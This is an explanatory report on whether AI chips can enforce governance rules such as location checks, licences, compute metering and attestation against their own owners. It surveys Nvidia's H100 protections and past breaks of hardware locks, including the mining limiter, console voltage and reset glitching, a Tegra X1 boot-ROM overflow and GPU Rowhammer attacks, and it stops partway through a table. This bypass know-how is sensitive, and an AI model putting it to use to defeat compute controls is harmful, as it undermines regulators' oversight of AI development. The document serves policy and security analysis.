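# Security problems of AI chips: breach history, untrusted supply chains and untrusted operating environments

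## What must an AI chip be trusted to do, and what protects it today?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Most of those in data centres are graphics processors (GPUs) designed by Nvidia and manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Google's TPUs are another kind. Developers use tens of thousands of these chips to train the largest AI models. Because the chips are physical objects from a handful of firms, governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, though there is evidence of large-scale smuggling.

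Some governments and researchers would like AI chips to include hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that runs on a device's own control processors) that report on or limit the chip's use to help enforce a rule or agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Such a mechanism is useful only if its reports are true and its limits hold, even when the chip's owner wants to defeat it.

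That condition changes who the chip must be protected from. A company that buys a server wants protection from outsiders, such as hackers, thieves and other customers on the same machine, and has no reason to attack its own hardware. For an export regulator or a treaty partner, the most likely attacker is the owner, who keeps the machine in a locked room and can spend years working on it. Some commercial chips already resist their owners. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, mentions iPhones, which block unauthorised apps, and the security chips that some multiplayer games use to stop cheating. But CNAS also warns that designers of commercial chip security do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

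### Four jobs for a chip

Location reporting would let a regulator check whether a chip is still in a permitted country, which is the aim of the Chip Security Act, a bill that US legislators introduced in 2025. In the most common proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the signer is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This locates the key, but not necessarily the chip. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could potentially extract the key. A computer in an approved country could then answer for a chip working somewhere else.

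A licence to run would make a chip stop unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version. Each licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. At start-up the chip checks for a licence with a valid signature, its own ID and a licence number higher than any it has used before. It records the licence number, counts down the cycles as it works, and halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 2 gigahertz would use up in just under six days.

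The scheme fails if the owner can erase the record of used licences, give thousands of chips the same ID, or load firmware from before the licensing rule. A smuggled chip that should have stopped within a week would then keep working until the hardware fails.

Metering means counting the computation that a chip performs, so that outsiders can check the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but regulators have no independent way to check the total that a developer reports. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that most research on this subject focuses on, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for a meter, since Nvidia built them for debugging and left them accessible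 through firmware interfaces. A meter that missed nine operations in ten would record a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU's threshold.

Attestation is a statement signed by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Attestation of workloads could let a developer prove that a particular safety evaluation took place, or that a training run left out a prohibited dataset, without showing anyone the model. The chip signs these statements with a secret attestation key, and anyone who copies the key can forge them. Even a genuine attestation covers only the work it describes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that it does not stop a developer from running other software that produces no such record.

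Someone who breaks a licence scheme gains computing power, but the regulator may notice that they have stopped requesting new licences. A forged report is harder to notice because it looks normal to the inspector who receives it. The jobs also differ in how soon they could be used. Ansari rates software-based location checks as a near-term prospect, but lists on-chip metering and workload attestation among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

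### Inside an AI server

All four jobs would run on a machine whose parts come from several firms. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's protections by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. Its main components, and the secrets in each, are roughly these:

| Part | Typical supplier | Keys and other secrets |
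| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator die | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | Permanent device identity key, attestation key, temporary keys for talking to the host |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No identity key, but model weights and data in readable form |
| Network card | Nvidia; some cloud firms fit their own | Keys for encrypting network traffic |
| Host processor | Intel or AMD; Nvidia in some systems | Its own attestation key, keys for encrypting main memory |
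| Management controller | Server maker, often with a chip from Aspeed | None of the accelerator's keys |
| External root of trust | Microchip | Keys for checking the GPU's firmware |

According to Petrie and Aarne, the die of an Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small control processors in addition to its arithmetic units. These processors run the firmware and handle security and general management. HBM, the stacked memory beside the die in the same package, has little or no programmable logic. It matters because it holds a model's weights unencrypted during use, since the GPU can only work on readable data.

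The host processor runs the operating system and the driver, the program that passes work to the GPU. The management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely monitor the server and change its settings, including some of the GPU's. Whoever operates the machine normally controls both. The network card carries traffic between servers, at up to 800 gigabits a second on Nvidia's ConnectX-8, and can also read the GPU's memory directly. This makes it a candidate for monitoring workloads, but a regulator could not assume that every server has the same card, because Amazon already fits its own in some Nvidia racks.

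Nvidia is designing more of the machine. For its Rubin platform, it designed the host processor, the GPU, the network card and the switches together. A regulator would have fewer firms to deal with, but would depend more on Nvidia.

### From power-on to a signed report

Every check on a chip starts from a root of trust, the small part of the chip, with its keys, on which all later checks depend. The manufacturer signs each piece of firmware with a private key. In secure boot, each piece runs only if its signature checks out. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's sequence from open driver code, patents, a post by an Nvidia engineer and their own experiments. Some of it remains uncertain, including which of two security processors does certain tasks. In outline, a report from an H100 depends on seven steps:

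1. **An outside chip checks the firmware.** On boards that have one, Microchip's CEC1736 controller verifies the GPU's stored firmware before the GPU may start. This works only while Nvidia's signing key stays secret. A thief with that key, or a corrupt employee with access to it, could make altered firmware look genuine.

2. **The version has to be recent enough.** A signature alone would admit every release that Nvidia ever signed, including those with known flaws. Rollback protection sets a minimum version number and stores it where it can only go up, often in fuses, which are tiny links that a chip can alter once and never restore. Somebody has to raise the number after each flaw comes to light. Until then, as Petrie notes, an owner can keep exploiting the flawed version.

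3. **The GPU repeats the check from inside.** A control processor on the die starts from permanent code and verifies its own firmware again. The check has to run correctly, and an attacker may try to disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the comparison, a form of fault injection known as glitching. On a device without defences, a bad signature can then pass. Designers commonly respond by repeating important steps and looking for inconsistent results.

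4. **More firmware arrives from the host.** The driver supplies the code for the GPU's main control processor, so this code passes through memory that the operator may control. The GPU copies in the first portion and verifies it, and that portion then loads and verifies the rest. The order matters, since an operator could swap code that the GPU had checked but not yet copied. The checking code also has to be free of exploitable bugs.

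5. **The GPU shuts out the host.** A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. In the H100's version, a protected virtual machine on the host processor agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and a firewall blocks the rest of the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control space. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what all of those do, so outsiders cannot confirm that leaving them open is safe.

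6. **The GPU derives its attestation key.** It combines a secret, which Nvidia burned into its fuses at manufacture, with measurements of the firmware it has loaded. Changed firmware therefore leads to a different key. The permanent device identity key signs a certificate for the new key, which ties it to that one GPU. The fused secrets must never leave the die, because an attacker who had them could imitate the GPU on another computer.

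7. **The GPU signs a report and a verifier checks it.** The report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia, using its own copy of the last one in case the driver supplies a false one. It asks Nvidia's servers whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia has to keep those values correct and revoke stolen keys, which it can only do if someone notices the theft.

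If all seven steps work, the verifier knows that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia product running approved firmware. It does not know where the GPU is, how much computation it has done or what the computation was for. Developers of a governance mechanism would have to add functions that report these facts and cover them with the same checks. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That suits a customer about to hand over secret data, but a regulator who wants to know what a chip did over the following three months needs continuing records.

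Nvidia's verification service combines the GPU's report with measurements from the host processor's Intel or AMD TEE. The protected virtual machine on that processor holds sensitive data before the GPU receives it and can fully configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that a break in the processor's protection effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well, even if nobody has tampered with the GPU.

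### Protection built for shared clouds

Nvidia introduced this system for customers who rent computers. Without it, the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones, has full access to system memory and GPU memory, as ACM Queue explains. Nvidia's system prevents the hypervisor from reading the protected virtual machine or the GPU's memory. A hospital could therefore use a cloud company's GPUs without letting the company's staff read patient records.

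In a 2024 paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found that these features served the needs of shared clouds and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", as quoted by Ansari. In their view, existing protections make circumvention somewhat more expensive but do not fully prevent it.

The H100 does have some protection against physical attacks. Nvidia lists these attacks among the risks that ordinary virtual machines leave open, and its threat model includes an operator who removes the GPU or taps the connection between GPU and host. Encrypting that connection defends against the tap. The threat model excludes more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring or the HBM inside. Gu and colleagues explain that dense packaging makes such probing difficult and likely to destroy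 the chip. This partly reassures a cloud customer worried about a rogue technician, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, because an owner with 10,000 GPUs can afford to ruin a few dozen to extract a useful key from one.

The H100's protected mode is also optional, and the operator can switch it off without a laboratory, using a software tool and a reset. The system does not guarantee availability either, so whoever controls the host can stop the GPU from working or responding to requests at will. A cloud customer would refuse to send data to a GPU without a valid report, but a regulator would need either a rule that treats a missing report as a violation or a chip that stops working without one.

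Later generations have extended the protection, mainly to larger groups of chips. Early software for the H100 could protect only one GPU at a time. A later mode allowed several, but left the traffic between them unencrypted for speed. Nvidia says that Blackwell, the next generation, supports up to eight GPUs with encryption on the links between them. For Rubin, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Nvidia's Vera host processor also supports confidential computing, which its predecessor, Grace, did not.

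This is real progress for workload attestation, because a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs and a report on one GPU reveals little about the run. But encrypting more links does not protect a key inside a package that someone opens. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering, and Nvidia's account of Blackwell's protections does not claim it either. So RAND's finding still seems right on the point that matters most for governance.

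Petrie and Aarne think that TEE-based records may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own chips. They are much less confident in these records against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, which a treaty between rival states would have to deal with.

There are three separate reasons to doubt a chip's report. First, attackers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE, and more breaches may follow on newer hardware. Second, all seven steps assume a trustworthy supply chain, in which nobody altered the die, the fused secrets or the Microchip controller before delivery, and the server went to the buyer who ordered it. Third, even a sound chip that arrives untouched will spend years in a building where its owner controls the power supply, the host software and physical access.

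## How have chip locks fared against their owners?

Companies have often sold devices with locks that buyers wanted to remove. Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency, and console makers have spent decades trying to stop players from running copied games or their own software. These are the closest precedents for governance controls, because the attackers owned the hardware, could open it and had years to work on it. Hobbyists also tend to publish what they find, so these cases are unusually well documented.

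### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in bulk, and gamers struggled to find any. Miners of Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, had to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle as fast as possible, which GPUs do well. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) put the earnings from a single top-end card at about $15 a day.

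Nvidia announced its remedy on 18 February 2021 (Wuebbling, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second, by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of cards with no display outputs. The limiter became known as Lite Hash Rate (LHR). In effect, the product was supposed to enforce a rule about what its owner could compute.

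Smith and Cutress doubted from the start that the limit would last, because it worked through the driver. Miners would need to hack only one driver, which anyone could then install on any RTX 3060. Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo insisted that the limit relied on more than the driver. In a tweet quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, he described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware). In a scheme like this the parts check one another, so the card should reject an altered driver.

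The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February with a limit on its cryptocurrency mining speed. By 15 March, owners had discovered that they could remove the limit by installing one of Nvidia's own drivers. Nvidia said that a beta driver for developers "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Liu, in *Nvidia Hacks Its Own GeForce RTX 3060 Anti-Mining Lock (Updated)*, measured 28 million hashes per second (MH/s) with an ordinary driver and 48 MH/s with the beta driver, both at about 118 watts. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies stayed on other websites.

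The beta driver lifted the limit only on cards with a monitor attached and a fast connection to the motherboard, which the cards in a mining rig often lack. HotHardware's *Simple GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Crypto Limiter Bypass Discovered* describes a test in which an RTX 3060 installed as the second card in a computer reached only 22 MH/s. Miners soon found that they could get around the monitor requirement with a dummy plug, a small connector that imitates a monitor. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Fool Nvidia's Anti-Mining Limiter With $6 HDMI Dummy Plug* reports that one user ran four cards this way at about 48 MH/s each. Tom's Hardware later reported that another user got a combined 337 MH/s from seven cards.

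Nvidia then introduced an updated limiter and extended it to almost the whole RTX 30 series. This version lasted longer, but in August 2021 the mining-software company NiceHash announced a method that recovered 70% of full performance, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). A rival program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time.

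NiceHash released a full unlock in May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports another test of the same model, in which the rate rose from 85–88 to 117 MH/s. It also says that Lapsus$, the hackers who stole files from Nvidia that year, had threatened to publish their own bypass. A third version of the limiter held two other models to roughly half speed. NiceHash soon got those to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

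Ethereum stopped using GPU mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, a new Nvidia driver removed the limiter. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), an RTX 3080 Ti's speed at mining a closely related currency rose from 75 to over 103 MH/s.

### Which part of the limiter failed?

The March 2021 failure was a release mistake. The beta driver was genuine Nvidia software, so even a perfect handshake would have accepted it. Makers of governance mechanisms would run the same risk, because engineers need test versions with the controls switched off, and a single signed copy that leaves the company is enough to defeat the controls. Rollback protection lets a maker block a bad release afterwards, but only on chips that receive the update, and an owner who prefers the bad release will not install the update. A regulator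 that issues licences could at least require the update before renewing them.

The dummy plug worked because Nvidia's driver used the monitor and the connection speed as signs that a card belonged to a gamer, and both were easy to fake.

NiceHash's full unlock is harder to classify because the company did not explain how it worked. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reports that the tool removed the limit only for Ethereum's algorithm and left the limits on other algorithms in place. Breaking the handshake would probably have removed all the limits at once, so NiceHash more likely found a way to mine Ethereum without triggering the detector. None of the published bypasses shows that anyone broke the cryptography.

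Billy Tallis, a colleague of Smith and Cutress at the hardware site AnandTech, anticipated this in a comment under their article. He thought Nvidia could make a secure lock, and that the difficult part was working out when it should be on. Ethereum was a fairly easy case, since a cryptocurrency cannot change its algorithm without splitting into two currencies, but an AI developer can rewrite a training program at any time. A control that has to distinguish training from other work, or a permitted model from a forbidden one, would therefore be more fragile than LHR. Petrie's licence avoids this problem because it counts clock cycles, whatever the chip is computing.

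The limiter also probably achieved little while it worked. In *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, Ridley quotes NiceHash's view that it "did not discourage miners at all". NiceHash had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a slowed card could still earn money. Similarly, a smuggler whose AI chips ran at half speed could try to buy twice as many.

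The updated limiter still did some good before it failed, cutting many miners' Ethereum output by almost a third between August 2021 and May 2022. By the time of the full unlock, an RTX 3080 Ti earned only about $3.50 a day, and GPU mining of Ethereum ended four months later.

### How a glitch gets past a signature check

Console makers relied on secure boot. Nobody is likely to forge a modern signature by calculation, so attackers disturb the processor while it checks the signature.

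Voltage glitching is an attack that briefly collapses a processor's supply voltage to cause errors. In each clock cycle, electrical signals pass through the processor's transistors and have to settle before the next tick. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so during a glitch some signals arrive late, and the processor may skip an instruction or carry on with a wrong value. It resumes normal operation once the voltage recovers. *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks* (Giller, 2015) lists authentication checks, bounds checks and memory accesses among the possible targets. The timing must be precise, because a glitch a nanosecond too early or too late may crash the device instead.

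Microsoft's Xbox 360, released in 2005, had signed and encrypted software but no defence against this kind of attack. Hackers found a software flaw within a year, and Microsoft fixed it with an update. In August 2011, a hacker known as GliGli published an attack that software could not fix, which disturbed the processor's reset signal rather than its voltage. Before running the next piece of code, the console compared a hash of it with the correct value. GliGli's own account, Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, explains that a pulse too short to restart the processor made this comparison return "no differences", so the console ran code it should have rejected.

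The attack worked about one time in four. The console normally gave up after five failed starts, but GliGli had replaced the firmware on the console's management chip with a version that kept restarting it until the glitch worked. A limit on failed attempts is therefore useful only if the owner cannot rewrite the firmware that enforces it.

Later hackers made the attack cheaper and more reliable. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, written by a researcher who took part, describes years of competing add-on chips, some of which needed several minutes to start a console. Then someone posted circuit diagrams of the later models in an online chat group. The diagrams showed a much better way to slow the processor down, which made the attack easier to time. The researcher eventually made the console's own management chip send the pulse, so no add-on chip was needed. A used Xbox 360 cost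 about $30 by then, so replacing one ruined by a mistake cost little.

The management controller in an AI server might be able to disturb an accelerator in this way, depending on how the board is wired, so designers should not assume that a glitch needs outside equipment.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft designed its next console, released in 2013, to resist physical attacks. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on the design, Chen (2019) said that owners had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. His team decided not to trust data from the disk, flash storage or even main memory, and built a custom chip with AMD to support this. At the time of the talk, the console had been on sale for almost six years and nobody had cracked it to enable piracy.

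The design also assumed that some layers would fail. According to the abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One*, a 2026 talk at the RE//verse reverse-engineering conference, Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys over time, so someone who broke one version could not use it to decrypt or run later ones. The boot ROM, the first code that runs at power-on, could not be changed because it is part of the silicon. Microsoft kept it to about 19 kilobytes of executable code and added redundant checks and random delays to make glitching harder.

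In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to break it, with an attack called Bliss. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes two voltage glitches during a single start-up:

- **Disabling memory protection.** The boot ROM runs a loop that sets up barriers between areas of memory. The first glitch makes the processor skip this loop, so it can now run data as if it were code.
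- **Redirecting the processor.** The boot ROM then copies in a header for the next piece of software, whose contents the attacker can choose. The second glitch corrupts this copying, and the processor jumps to the attacker's data and runs it.

The attack happens before the signature checks, so it bypasses Microsoft's two separate signature systems. The attacker controls the security processor and can decrypt every later stage of the firmware.

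Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both work in about one start-up in 10,000, but the console allows unlimited attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. At one attempt a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, 30,000 attempts would take a little over eight hours.

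Finding the right timing took much more work. Microsoft had disabled the usual debugging connections, so Gaasedelen built his own measuring tools and inferred what the processor was doing from side channels, such as power consumption and reads from the flash storage. The campaigns involved between 100,000 and several million restarts, and a million would take about eleven and a half days at the same illustrative rate. Other attackers would not have to repeat all of that research, but they would still need to modify and tune each console.

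The attack affects the original 2013 Xbox One. *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One's Boot ROM*, a Particle.news summary, reports that the later Xbox One S and X are unaffected. Microsoft cannot fix the older consoles, because no update can change boot code in the silicon, and the software that loads after that code starts too late to prevent the glitches.

Bliss was the first public break of the console's boot ROM, but apparently not the first useful exploit. A commenter on Hacker News says people had already copied games from the console with an earlier exploit called Collateral Damage. The root of trust went twelve years without a public break, but a regulator should not expect every layer of software above it to last as long.

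### A programming mistake in Nvidia's Tegra X1

The Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in March 2017, uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. In April 2018, Katherine Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched revealed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM that an attacker could exploit without glitching. The attacker needed physical access to the console and a USB connection.

Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traces the flaw to a recovery mode meant for repairing devices. The chip accepts only signed recovery commands, but it loads the incoming data into memory before checking the signature. It also answers routine USB requests, and for some of these the boot ROM copies as many bytes as the other computer asks for. The correct answer to one such request is two bytes long, but an attacker could ask for 65,535, and the excess overwrote the record of which code to run next. The attacker's code then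 ran before the chip had blocked access to the secrets stored in its fuses, which compromised the whole root of trust.

Nvidia could make small corrections to this boot ROM in the factory by burning fuses. It then secured each finished chip by burning another fuse, which marked the chip as ready for sale and blocked further corrections, so the bug became permanent. Nvidia could fix the bug in new chips, but Temkin had no solution to propose for those already sold.

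Temkin published partly because other groups seemed to have the same or an equivalent exploit, including one that planned to sell it. Another group, fail0verflow, released its version the same week. The date a break becomes public is therefore a poor guide to when someone first achieved it.

Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) notes that Nintendo might still detect hacked consoles and ban them from online play. A regulator could similarly refuse to trust reports from a compromised model of AI chip. But a smuggler running a private training cluster may not need to report to anyone, and can use the chips without any online service.

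| Product | Time to first public break | Access needed | Repeatability | Fix for units already sold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 limiter | 18 days | A downloaded driver; a dummy plug for extra cards | Worked reliably | No way to recall the leaked driver |
| Xbox 360 | About 1 year by software; nearly 6 years by reset glitch | Opened console and a small circuit for the glitch | About 1 try in 4, repeated automatically | Yes for the software flaw, no for the glitch |
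| Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch | 13 months | Physical access and USB | Worked reliably | No; only new chips could have a fix |
| Xbox One boot ROM, 2013 hardware | Over 12 years | Opened console and precise glitching equipment | About 1 try in 10,000 after tuning | No |

### How long does a lock need to last?

A lock on an AI chip only has to last until the chip no longer matters much, and AI chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 and has since followed it with Blackwell and Rubin. If an AI chip's root of trust could last as long as the Xbox One's, its owner would break it only after several newer generations had replaced the chip.

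This is a serious argument for governance mechanisms. It answers the common objection that hackers eventually break everything, because a lock may hold for long enough to serve its purpose. But the Xbox One is the best result on record, and there are several reasons to expect AI chips to do worse.

Most devices have been hacked much faster. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post, lists how long it took to hack about a dozen products: a day for the iPad, 11 days for the iPhone, a month for the Nintendo Wii, two months for Sony's PSP and four for the original Xbox. Products with better security generally took longer. But Nintendo's GameCube took a year despite its weak protection, because the hackers were busy with the Xbox.

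The locks on Sony's PlayStation 3 held for about four years, which the blog post attributes to a lack of motive. Sony originally let owners install Linux, a free operating system, so hobbyists could run their own programs without breaking the locks. In September 2009 Sony began selling a version without that option. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) counts from then and gives a figure of 12 months. Some readers of the blog post disagreed, arguing that piracy had always been the real motive and that a commercial hack would have taken months to develop anyway. The dates alone cannot settle this disagreement, but they show how much the result depends on the starting date.

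The Xbox One raises the same question, because it had an official developer mode that allowed home-made software and most of its games were also available on PCs. Several commenters on Hacker News think this is why it survived so long. Another replies that the people who broke the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and could not. Both views are probably partly right. The number of attempts that Bliss needed is good evidence that the protections were strong, but surviving for twelve years is weaker evidence than surviving twelve years of full-time work by a well-funded team would be.

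No developer mode could satisfy a government that wants unrestricted AI computing, because the lock exists to deny it that computing. Such a government could assign dozens of specialists to breaking the lock and would keep any success secret. A company that can get a licence by applying for one has much less reason to try. The console record is therefore more encouraging for domestic regulation than for a treaty between rivals.

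The high price and scarcity of AI chips favour their defenders. Hobbyists can ruin several $30 consoles while they learn, but a data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and few amateurs have one to spare. There are also far fewer accelerators than consoles in circulation. According to bushing and colleagues, there were 73 million Wiis, and a million people used the unofficial software that the team had helped to create. A community of that size finds bugs and shares improvements without any individual attacker having to pay for the work.

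But scarcity would not stop a state or a large company, and some limitations of console attacks would matter little to either. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls Bliss impractical for widespread use. That is true for someone who wants to play a game right away, but the operator of an AI cluster could wait hours for a successful start and then run the chip for months. An attacker who only wants to copy an attestation key might need to succeed just once.

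Someone with enough H100s could also use them for a large training run years from now, though they would spend more on electricity than with newer chips. So a regulator could not ignore a generation of chips just because a better one is on sale.

Microsoft's approach suggests how to limit the damage. It kept the permanent code small and made everything above it replaceable, and the attack did not work on later versions of the console. An AI chip maker could do the same and revise the boot ROM with each generation. If a regulator learned that one generation had been broken, it could then stop accepting reports from those chips and keep relying on newer ones.

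## What can software alone break on an AI chip?

A software-only attack spreads much faster than the glitching attacks on consoles, which required everyone who copied them to open their own machine and physically work on it. Once NiceHash had its unlock for Nvidia's mining cards, any miner could download it. A similar program for AI chips might work on 10,000 chips about as easily as on one, and its author could be in another country.

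For governance, it matters which part of the machine the program takes over. A program that controls the host also controls its operating system and the GPU's driver. One that controls the GPU's memory can access model weights, data and running programs. One that controls the signed firmware would have access to the code that checks licences, counts operations and signs reports. An owner already controls the host, and normally the GPU's memory unless the GPU is in its protected mode, but is not supposed to be able to control the firmware.

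Security researchers usually assume a different attacker, one who rents time on a computer and wants to steal from the other customers or take over the server. They can correctly report full control of a server without having found anything its owner couldn't already do.

### Flipping bits by reading memory

The most striking recent attacks on GPUs use Rowhammer, a way of changing data in memory without writing to it. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. This is normally harmless, but a program that reads the same row thousands of times between two refreshes can disturb a neighbouring cell enough to turn a 1 into a 0, or the reverse. The attacker needs no permission to access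 the neighbouring row, which may belong to someone else's program.

Newer memory chips track heavily used rows and give their neighbours an extra refresh. But the tracking circuit can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers can fill it with decoy rows.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. This workstation card has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of memory that sits in separate chips around the GPU. Nvidia does not publish how the card arranges its memory, so they worked out the layout from small differences in access time. Reads from a single thread were too slow to flip any bits, so they ran many threads in parallel. They found eight bit flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip). The same methods produced none on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with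 HBM.

A single bit flip can ruin a model. The researchers attacked five image-recognition networks whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Part of each number is an exponent, and a flip from 0 to 1 in the exponent's top bit multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. One such flip cut the accuracy of a network called ResNet50 from 80% to less than 0.1%. Of the four flips the researchers tried, two landed on that bit, while the other two landed on less important bits and had almost no effect.

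This attack harms other users, and the attacker has to share a GPU with them. Nvidia's confidential computing mode prevents that sharing by giving the whole GPU to one customer. A developer who wanted to evade a rule would gain nothing from using the attack to wreck its own model.

### From one flipped bit to the whole server

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, flipped bits that are more valuable to an attacker, those in the GPU's page tables. Each program on a GPU has its own numbering of memory, and a page table translates those numbers into real locations. The GPU keeps page tables in the same memory as ordinary data. The researchers arranged for one of their own table entries to sit on a vulnerable memory cell and flipped a bit in it, so that the entry pointed to another page table. They could then edit that second table and give themselves access to any location in the GPU's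 memory.

They did this on an A6000 and used the access to copy secret keys from Nvidia's cryptography library while another program was using it. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of some models from as much as 80% to zero.

The attack reached the host from the GPU through a different kind of flaw, in Nvidia's driver. Servers have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, but it leaves some shared buffers open so that the GPU and its driver can exchange messages. The driver used numbers from those buffers without checking them, and a false item count made it overwrite memory that the GPU could not reach directly. The researchers used this to become root, the user with full control of the operating system. This part of the attack worked on driver versions from 545 to 580.

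Nvidia could close this route by making the driver check what it receives. The bit flips are harder to fix because they come from the physics of the memory. *GDDRHammer*, by a separate team (Hu, Brown and colleagues), describes a Rowhammer attack on a GPU that also takes control of the host, but only with the IOMMU switched off.

### Defeating error correction

The simple remedy for these attacks was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data to detect and repair damage. Nvidia advised owners to switch it on, and AMD's *GPUHammer*, its response to the 2025 attack, recommends it for AMD's GDDR6 cards too. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. Two cloud companies were renting out cards of this kind with ECC off.

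The A6000's ECC adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip of another bit, in which case the card changes that bit and continues with bad data. Earlier attacks caused so few flips that two or three in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that obstacle by causing far more flips. Earlier GPU attacks read the target's neighbours and the decoys equally often, which wasted much of the available time. Attacks on ordinary computer memory had long read the neighbours more often, but a GPU merges repeated reads of the same row into one. *GPUThor* avoids this merging. The researchers also found that the memory applies its Rowhammer defence much less often than assumed, which leaves longer gaps to exploit.

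On four workstation cards with ECC off, GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. GPUThor reports this as 500 to 23,500 times more than earlier attacks, but those multiples compare the most vulnerable card it tested, an A5000, with earlier results from an A6000. On the A6000 itself, the increase was still about 150-fold over GDDRHammer and 7,000-fold over GPUHammer.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result |
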